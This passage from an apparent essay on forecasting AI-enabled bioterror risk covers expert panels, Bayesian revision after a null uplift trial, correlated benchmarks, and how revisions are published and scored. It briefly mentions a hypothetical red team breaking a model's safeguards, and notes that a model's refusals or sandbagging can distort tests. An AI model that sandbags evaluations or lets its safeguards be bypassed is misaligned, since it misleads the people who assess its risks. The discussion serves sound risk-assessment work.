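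Respondents did not expect a fivefold gain soon. After learning the 2025 results, the median respondent predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, which seems too narrow. If the true success rate were 7%, a new group of 77 people would produce about five successes, and one more or one fewer would put the result outside that range. The same people had been wrong by about 22 percentage points a few months earlier. They may have gone from overestimating AI's help to being too sure that the next trial would resemble the last.

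### Why the second panel also began at 0.3%

Active Site first approached the institute in August 2025, four months after SecureBio's result for o3. By then AI had met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%, yet the second panel's initial median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's baseline.

This does not show that anyone was inconsistent, because the second panel was a different group of people. It had virologists as a separate category and a larger share of superforecasters, and its members may never have accepted the 1.5% figure. The second definition of the event also added outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. This makes the gap between the estimates slightly harder to explain, because a broader event should have a higher probability.

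Differences between the panels may explain part of the gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it. Three quarters of the second panel gave estimates of 1% or less. Some respondents may not have known about o3's score, although it is hard to believe that many biosecurity experts were unaware of it.

More likely, the 1.5% was too high as an estimate of what the test result alone would mean. In the first study, the median expert gave 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Taken literally, the two estimates would make a high score on a written test more alarming than the practical ability the test is supposed to warn about. The experts probably imagined more than a test score. Someone who expects a result in the 2030s, and has to suppose that it arrives in early 2026, will naturally picture a world in which AI has advanced much faster in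 every way and will have two more years of rapid progress by 2028. When o3 passed the test, only the test score in that picture had become real, and the rest was still in doubt.

The two panels agree much more closely about practical skill. The first panel's estimate of 1.25% is close to the 1.3% that the second gave if half of the beginners completed the core tasks. The conditions differ and the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the panels disagreed mainly about how much a written test reveals. A forecaster should rely more on the answers about practical skill. When a condition like the virology score is met, a forecaster can reasonably treat the published 1.5% as an upper estimate and check which of the other developments the experts probably imagined have also happened.

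### Was the revision too small?

The forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which looks small given that the median respondent had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed and only 5.2% did. The panel's answers about a future trial provide one way to judge the size of the drop. They put the risk at 0.7% if the success rate was 25% and at 0.3% if it was 5%, a 57% reduction. The same proportional cut from 0.3% would have brought the forecast down to about 0.13%.

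That calculation treats the 2025 trial as if it had tested the models that people will use in 2028. Suppose instead that half of the original 0.3% came from beginners with AI help, and the rest from accidents, states and trained attackers. In an earlier example, a forecaster thought newer models might triple a beginner's odds, and the trial lowered the probability they gave this by one fifth, from 30% to about 24%. If the beginners' share of the risk also falls by one fifth, from 0.15% to 0.12%, the total becomes 0.27%, so by this standard the panel revised too much.

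The panel's 0.2% is midway between these two answers, about where I would have expected a careful forecaster to end up. New models make the trial's evidence about AI less relevant to 2028, but they don't change what the trial showed about the difficulty of the laboratory work, which most respondents had underestimated even for people without AI. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory.

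The 30 people who made no change may have taken the results into account, since a respondent whose calculation gave 0.27% would probably still have written 0.3%. The nine who raised their forecasts could also have had good reasons. Someone who started at 0.005% and then saw that the median was 0.3% might sensibly have moved up, even after a reassuring trial.

### Under-reaction and over-reaction

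Psychologists have studied revisions like these since the 1960s, using problems for which Bayes' rule gives a definite answer. One of Ward Edwards's experiments used two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other the reverse. The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight were red and four were blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the final odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. Most people said between 70% and 80%, and Edwards called this tendency to revise too little conservatism.

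In other experiments, people made the opposite error. After reading a vivid description of a person, they often ignored how common that kind of person was, and so reacted far too strongly to weak evidence. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed an explanation for both errors. They argued that people focus on how striking a result is and give too little weight to how much data it rests on or how reliable it is, so they over-react to a dramatic result from a poor source and under-react to an undramatic result from a good one. More recent experiments by Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler fit this pattern, as people inferred too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones.

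On this account, forecasters of misuse should be most careful with results like "AI beats 94% of virologists". The first panel's 1.5% may have been an over-reaction to such a result. People could easily neglect a dull result like the trial's "no significant difference". But the trial was small, so we can't conclude that it warranted as strong a reaction as the chips in Edwards's experiment.

Small revisions can also be a sign of skill. In data from geopolitical forecasting tournaments, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that the most accurate forecasters tended to revise often and in small steps. Such steps suit a steady flow of modest evidence, but a successful attack would justify a large revision.

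The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI's danger to humanity examined each other's arguments. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved substantially towards the other, although the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants had been selected because they disagreed, and they had no experiment like Active Site's to settle any part of the dispute.

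A series of revisions can show whether a forecaster under-reacts, which a single revision rarely does. If someone's revisions tend to continue in the same direction, such as from 0.3% to 0.25%, then 0.2%, then 0.15%, each step was probably too small. If the revisions tend to reverse, the steps were probably too large. This test requires the same people to answer the same question many times, and neither of the institute's biology studies asked them to do that.

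### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel could eventually supply such a series. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on the May and June 2026 round, which also included superforecasters and members of the public.

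The panel estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. Experts and superforecasters thought that if the event happened, there was an even chance it would be by 2035. The experts' figures correspond to roughly 4% a year, more than ten times the biology panels' 0.3%.

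Most of that difference comes from the definition, which sets the threshold at 50 deaths rather than 100,000 and doesn't require anyone to intend the harm. Respondents most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. They ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents. A forecaster can't use the 62% as a misuse forecast without first estimating how much of it comes from misuse.

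The panel also estimated the likelihood of a much larger catastrophe, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts' median estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. As in the virology test, these forecasts are conditional, so respondents may have imagined a rapid-progress world that differs from the slow one in many ways besides AI's abilities. Forecasters can still use these figures to revise their estimates. For example, if slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a forecaster who raised the chance of rapid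 progress from 20% to 40% after a series of strong test results would raise the 2050 forecast from 1.8% to 2.6%.

Cybercrime is the only subject in this round whose forecasts can soon be checked against real data. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The median expert expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, which implies growth of about 14% and 22% a year. Even the rapid scenario is below the recent trend, which would bring losses to about $87 billion by 2031. The experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, since three years is a short period and a few large frauds can distort the trend. But if losses keep growing at the old rate and the panel keeps raising its forecasts only a little each time, it would be under-reacting. The first check will be the total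 for 2026, which the median expert puts at $25 billion if progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

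## Combining mixed results and publishing the revision

In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but readers cannot see how any respondent got from the trial result to a new forecast. If forecasters write down each step of their reasoning, readers can find the one they disagree with.

### One revision from start to finish

Suppose a forecaster starts with the figures from the earlier example. They put a 30% probability on AI giving beginners large uplift, and estimate a yearly risk of 1.0% if it does and 0.2% if it doesn't, which gives an overall risk of 0.44% a year. The forecaster then receives four pieces of news. All the numbers that follow are invented.

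The leading model gets a strong score on a new, harder written test. The forecaster had given this a 90% chance if the model provides large uplift and a 60% chance if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model provides large uplift rise from 0.43 to 0.64, which is a probability of 39%. The forecast rises to 0.51%.

Next, a laboratory trial of the same model finds no significant effect. The trial had an 81% chance of detecting large uplift and a 5% chance of a false alarm, so a null result had a 19% chance if large uplift exists and a 95% chance if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by 19/95, or one fifth, lowers them to 0.13, which lowers the belief to about 11% and the forecast to 0.29%. If the trial had come before the written test, the belief would have ended at the same 11%.

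Then a red team breaks the model's safeguards, and the developer doesn't repair them. This raises the risk if the model provides uplift, but it isn't evidence about uplift itself. The forecaster's 1.0% estimate of the risk with large uplift had assumed that safeguards would stop one fifth of the extra risk from AI. (In earlier examples, 1.0% was the risk with no safeguards.) Without safeguards, the extra risk rises from 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points, and the risk with large uplift rises to 1.2%. The overall forecast rises only to 0.31%, because the forecaster now thinks large uplift is unlikely.

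Finally, developers have released better models since the trial began. The forecaster assumes that if the older model gave large uplift, the newer ones do too, and that if it didn't, there is a 15% chance that the newer ones do. The probability that the newer models give large uplift is then 11% plus 15% of the remaining 89%, or about 25%.

| After | Belief in large uplift | Risk with large uplift | Forecast |
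|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 1.0% | 0.44% |
| Strong written test | 39% | 1.0% | 0.51% |
| Null trial | 11% | 1.0% | 0.29% |
| Safeguard failures | 11% | 1.2% | 0.31% |
| Allowance for newer models | 25% | 1.2% | 0.45% |

The forecast ends almost where it began, although the forecaster has learned that the older model probably gave little uplift, that the safeguards don't work, and that nobody has tested the newer models on beginners.

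The 15% is the least well-supported number in the calculation. It should depend on whether newer models have overcome the problems that stopped participants in the trial, such as bad advice about DNA fragments. A forecaster could instead allow for newer models by weakening the trial's likelihood ratio from the start, as in the earlier example where it fell from 6.1 to about 1.3, but should not do both, because that would count the age of the tested model twice.

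Some experimental evidence supports revising the belief first and the forecast second. *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026) found that people under-reacted to signals when they inferred an underlying state, but over-reacted to the same signals when they revised forecasts of future outcomes. Someone who goes straight from a trial result to an attack probability is making the second kind of revision. Working through the odds should reduce both errors, though the experiment did not test that remedy on misuse forecasts.

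### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at the values used above.

| Input | Value used | Range tried | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with large uplift | 1.2% | 0.4% to 3.6% | 0.25% to 1.04% |
| Risk without it | 0.2% | 0.07% to 0.6% | 0.35% to 0.75% |
| Chance that newer models succeed where the older one didn't | 15% | 0% to 40% | 0.31% to 0.67% |
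| Trial's likelihood ratio | 1/5 | 1/10 to 1/2 | 0.40% to 0.56% |
| Starting belief | 30% | 15% to 50% | 0.39% to 0.55% |
| Written test's likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 1 to 3 | 0.42% to 0.52% |

The risk with large uplift is the input that matters most, and neither the written test nor the trial measured it. It depends heavily on how many people would attempt an attack. The order of the inputs also depends on the range given to each, but the range for this one is modest. Righetti gave a 90% interval from 0.15% to 13% for the corresponding figure in his model.

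Of the inputs that AI tests can inform, the allowance for newer models affects the forecast most and the written test affects it least. A funder who wants to improve the forecast should therefore fund a trial of current models before funding another written test.

### Tests that share their errors

The forecaster multiplied the ratios for the written test and the trial. That is correct only if the two results are independent once we know whether the model gives large uplift. The tests used the same model but very different methods, so treating them as independent is a tolerable approximation. It would be a poor one for three written tests of the same model. If each had a ratio of 1.5, multiplying them would give 3.4 and raise a 30% belief to 59%.

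Tests can share errors for several reasons. If they use the same model, its refusals or sandbagging can distort all of them. A team that gives models only simple software tools will probably underestimate their ability in every test it runs. Tests that use the same method also have the same limits, so running more written tests won't show whether a beginner can keep cells alive.

Scores on general benchmarks are strongly correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all of 12 benchmarks. A single underlying dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores, and models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on every other. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Both analyses took their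 scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, so the second finding doesn't independently confirm the first. An error in how the company runs its tests would affect both.

Extra tests may still be useful. Zhu predicted scores on a missing benchmark somewhat better with several dimensions than with one, although the advantage reversed under another kind of statistical method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions a second dimension, common in Anthropic's Claude models, that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. These were general benchmarks, so a forecaster can only guess how much tests of dangerous biology overlap.

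Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out what overlapping sources are worth. If J sources have equally correlated errors, with correlation ρ, they are worth as much as this number of independent sources, in the form that *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives:

equivalent number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

When the correlation between tests is 0.5, three tests provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and five provide as much as about 1.7. An unlimited number would provide only as much as two. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) likewise conclude in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

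To reduce the combined weight of several tests, the forecaster can multiply their likelihood ratios and raise the product to the power of the equivalent number divided by J. For the three written tests, this gives 3.4 to the power of 0.5, or about 1.8, which raises the forecaster's belief from 30% to 44%. The full product of 3.4 would have raised it to 59%. The rule is exact if the errors are normally distributed and equally correlated. Otherwise it is a rule of thumb.

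The correlation ρ is a guess. The overlap Zhu measured can't be used for it, because scores also move together when some models are better than others, while ρ concerns the errors in judging one model. It is sensible to try a low and a high value. In this example, the belief ends at 48% with ρ = 0.3 and at 41% with ρ = 0.8.

With only two tests, it is often easier to estimate how likely the second result is given the first. A model that has already passed one hard virology test might have a 97% chance of passing another if it gives large uplift and a 90% chance if it doesn't. The second pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.08, so it is weak evidence of large uplift even if the score is impressive.

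The formula also applies to panels. If 65 forecasters have read the same reports and seen each other's answers, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, together they provide about as much information as three independent forecasters.

### Conditional forecasts must average to today's

Before the trial result arrived, the forecaster was at 0.51%. They could already have worked out what they would say afterwards. A null result had a 65% chance and would take the forecast to 0.29%. A positive result had a 35% chance and would take it to 0.93%. Weighted by their chances, the two forecasts average 0.51%, as they must:

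forecast today = chance of the result × forecast if it happens + chance that it doesn't × forecast if it doesn't

Suppose the forecaster had instead said 0.45% after a null result and 1.5% after a positive one. The weighted average would be about 0.81%, which is above today's forecast, so at least one of the numbers has to change. Today's forecast may be too low, the forecaster may be exaggerating how they would react, or a positive result may be less likely than they said.

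*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applies ten checks, including this equation, to forecasts by language models. Models whose forecasts were more consistent also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks, including one on conditional probabilities. But adjusting a model's forecasts to make them consistent did not improve its accuracy. Passing the check therefore doesn't prove that a forecast is good, though a failure shows that something needs attention.

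The check works for one person's forecasts but not for a panel's medians. Parry and colleagues reported a median of 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded in a repeat trial, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did, yet the panel's overall median after the first trial was 0.2%. One person who gave all four answers would be inconsistent unless they expected a success rate below 5%. But each median can come from a different person, and these four may come from different survey rounds, so they don't show that anyone made a mistake. Researchers who have the individual answers could check whether each person's forecasts were consistent.

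The equation concerns the average future forecast, not the most likely one. In the example, the trial has a 65% chance of lowering the forecast, but that gives the forecaster no reason to lower it in advance. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) shows that the likely direction of a revision is normally predictable for rare events with a deadline. If an attack has a constant 0.3% chance each year, the forecast for an attack before the end of 2028 should be 0.9% with three years left, 0.6% with two and 0.3% with one. A run of revisions in the same direction is therefore a sign of under-reaction only if the passage of time doesn't explain it.

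### Intervals, averages and disagreement

Publishing only 0.45% would make the forecast look far more certain than it is. Righetti's 90% intervals run from about one seventh of his central figure to about ten times that figure. If the worked forecast is about as uncertain, its 90% interval is roughly 0.06% to 4%. The unrounded result is 0.447%, which is 0.4% to one significant figure, so the forecaster should publish "0.4% a year (90% interval 0.06% to 4%)".

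Rounding can make a small revision look large. If the old forecast is 0.44% and the new one has already been rounded to 0.45%, rounding both again to one decimal place gives 0.4% and 0.5%, which looks like a 25% increase even though the forecast barely changed.

A panel also has to choose which average to use, such as the mean or the median. For example, five invented forecasts of 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 5% have the same median (0.3%) and quartiles as the first survey by Parry and colleagues. Their mean is about 1.3%, more than four times the median. If the highest forecast rose from 5% to 10%, the mean would rise to about 2.3% but the median would not change.

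The mean is the right figure for someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be correct and wants to calculate expected deaths. The median is safer if the extreme answers may be careless. I would lead with the median and print the mean beside it. Switching between them from one edition to the next is worse than using either consistently, because readers will mistake the difference for a change in the forecast.

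A report should also show disagreement between forecasters separately from each forecaster's uncertainty. Suppose one expert says 0.01%, with an interval from 0.005% to 0.02%, and another says 1%, with an interval from 0.5% to 2%. Two other experts both say 0.1%, each with an interval from 0.005% to 2%. A report that gave only the overall range would describe the two pairs identically, even though the first pair should compare assumptions and the second needs more data.

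Righetti shows his own interval separately from his reviewers', which is good practice. But each end of the reviewers' interval is their median answer for that end, so the interval shows a typical reviewer's uncertainty and doesn't show how far apart the reviewers were. Murray and colleagues simulate each expert's estimates separately before mixing the results, so they could publish both the uncertainty of individual experts and the disagreement between them.

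### Frequencies and official words

Many readers find "about 1 in 300 a year" easier to picture than 0.3%. "Once in 300 years" is a worse choice because it can suggest that an attack is a long way off. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is about 3%, or 1 in 34. Changes are easier to follow when the second number stays fixed, as in "from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000", because "from 1 in 333 to 1 in 500" can look like an increase.

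Official verbal scales are too coarse to be much use at this level. The lowest category for American intelligence analysts, "almost no chance" or "remote", covers 1% to 5%, so a forecast of 0.4% falls below the scale. The British government's "remote chance" covers probabilities up to about 5%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "exceptionally unlikely" for 0% to 1%. A forecast could rise tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5%, without changing category on any of these scales.

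These scales suit the questions their users usually face, and they stop two analysts from using "unlikely" to mean different things. For misuse forecasts, the words should accompany a number. The UK's National Risk Register is more useful because it has numerical bands below 0.2% and from 0.2% to 1%. Righetti notes that his AI scenario would move the risk into a more worrying category on such a register. With bands, though, a forecast near 0.2% can change category after a trivial revision.

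### A change log and results named in advance

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria. They found that some commitments had become weaker over time, and that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was a legitimate adaptation or a retreat. Forecasts have the same problem. A fall from 0.4% to 0.3% might reflect new evidence about AI from a trial, or it might reflect only a corrected error, a narrower definition of an epidemic or a shorter forecast period.

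An entry for the worked revision might read:

> As of 1 March 2027, the yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker is 0.4% (90% interval 0.06% to 4%), unchanged since 1 June 2026. The probability that models give large uplift fell from 30% to 25%, but the yearly probability of such an epidemic if they do rose from 1.0% to 1.2%. These estimates reflect a strong result on a written test, a trial with a null result, unrepaired safeguard failures and newer models. The weakest assumption is a 15% chance that newer models give large uplift where the older one did not.

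For each test, the log should also record the exact model version, the date, whether safeguards were on, the computing budget and the number of attempts. It should record how the testers scored refusals and cheating, and whether the developer could block publication.

It should then list results that would trigger a revision. Righetti did this when he defined his two thresholds as study results that somebody could actually obtain. For the worked forecast, the list might include:

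| Result | New forecast |
|---|---|
| A trial of current models, as good as the last one, finds large uplift | 1.0% |
| The same trial finds no significant effect | 0.26% |
| The developer repairs the safeguards, and a retest confirms it | 0.40% |

The first two rows pass the coherence check. A positive result has a 24% chance, and the weighted average of the two forecasts is 0.45%. Publishing these numbers makes it harder for a forecaster to explain away an unwelcome result later. The numbers are only commitments to recalculate, though. If the forecaster has a good reason to depart from them, such as a fault in the trial, that reason belongs in the log.

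Companies can use the same results to decide what to do. Stelling and colleagues favour rules that set how strong protections must be at each level of measured danger. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so a forecaster who reports 1.0% will rarely find a published limit to compare it with.

The timing of a trigger matters most for open-weight models. In his post for METR, Righetti explains that his plan for a trial every six months assumes developers can reverse their decisions. The developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards after a worrying trial, but an open-weight release cannot be undone, so a trigger that depends on a trial after release comes too late.

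### Scoring forecasters without a disaster

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, use a version that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst):

score = 2 × (1 − probability given to what actually happened)²

After a year without an attack, a forecaster who said 0.1% scores 0.000002 and one who said 1% scores 0.0002. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the second forecaster put the risk ten times higher. Each year without an attack favours the lower forecast by a ratio of only about 1.009, so it would take about 250 such years to reach odds of 10 to 1 in its favour.

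Trial outcomes separate forecasters much faster. If a trial finds no effect, someone who gave a positive result a 35% chance scores 0.245 and someone who gave it 70% scores 0.98, where lower is better. Parry and colleagues scored their 12 questions about the trial with a rule that rewards forecast ranges for being both accurate and informative. Errors on a single trial are probably correlated, so the questions amount to fewer than 12 independent tests of skill.

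Scores are also a better guide to forecasting skill than impressions. In an example from Lewis, ten events each have a 90% chance of happening, and nine happen. On nine questions, a forecaster who says 99% every time looks wiser than a crowd that says 90%, but the forecaster's average score is worse (0.196 against 0.180, where lower is better) because of the tenth.

A forecaster's revisions provide another test. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, add up the squares of a forecaster's changes. For a question that gets resolved, this total should on average equal p × (1 − p), where p is the first forecast. Forecasts in geopolitical tournaments moved about 20% too much by this standard. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the total movement across all questions is at least 3, which requires about 14 resolved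 questions that start at 30%, but about 670 that start at 0.45%. The test could therefore work on a series of questions about trials and benchmarks, but not on forecasts of the epidemic itself.

Forecasters who score well on questions about trial results have shown that they can judge how much AI helps beginners, which is the belief in the worked example, but not that they can judge how many people would attack, which matters more to the final number. Questions about arrests for attempted attacks, or about how soon an open-weight model will match a closed one, would test other parts of a misuse forecast. I would give extra weight to forecasters who do well on several kinds of question, but nobody has shown how far such skill carries over to events that have never happened.

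### When "no change" is the right result

Sometimes the forecast should stay the same. The forecaster may have expected the result whether or not AI gives large uplift, as with another high score on a saturated test. The result may change the forecast by too little to show after rounding. Or several large changes may cancel out, as they did in the worked example.

A forecaster should publish "no change" in these cases too, with a date and the calculation. Otherwise readers can't tell whether anyone has checked the forecast against the new evidence. In the worked example, a reader who saw only the first and last figures also wouldn't know that the forecast fell to 0.29% before it recovered, or that the recovery rests on a guess about untested models.

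Habit is a bad reason to keep a forecast unchanged. Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 tournament forecasters and found that those who often re-entered their previous forecast were slightly less accurate. Their statistical model predicts a Brier score of 0.37 for someone who does this 37% of the time and 0.35 for someone who does it 1% of the time. This small difference did not clearly appear among superforecasters, who may have had better reasons for keeping their forecasts.
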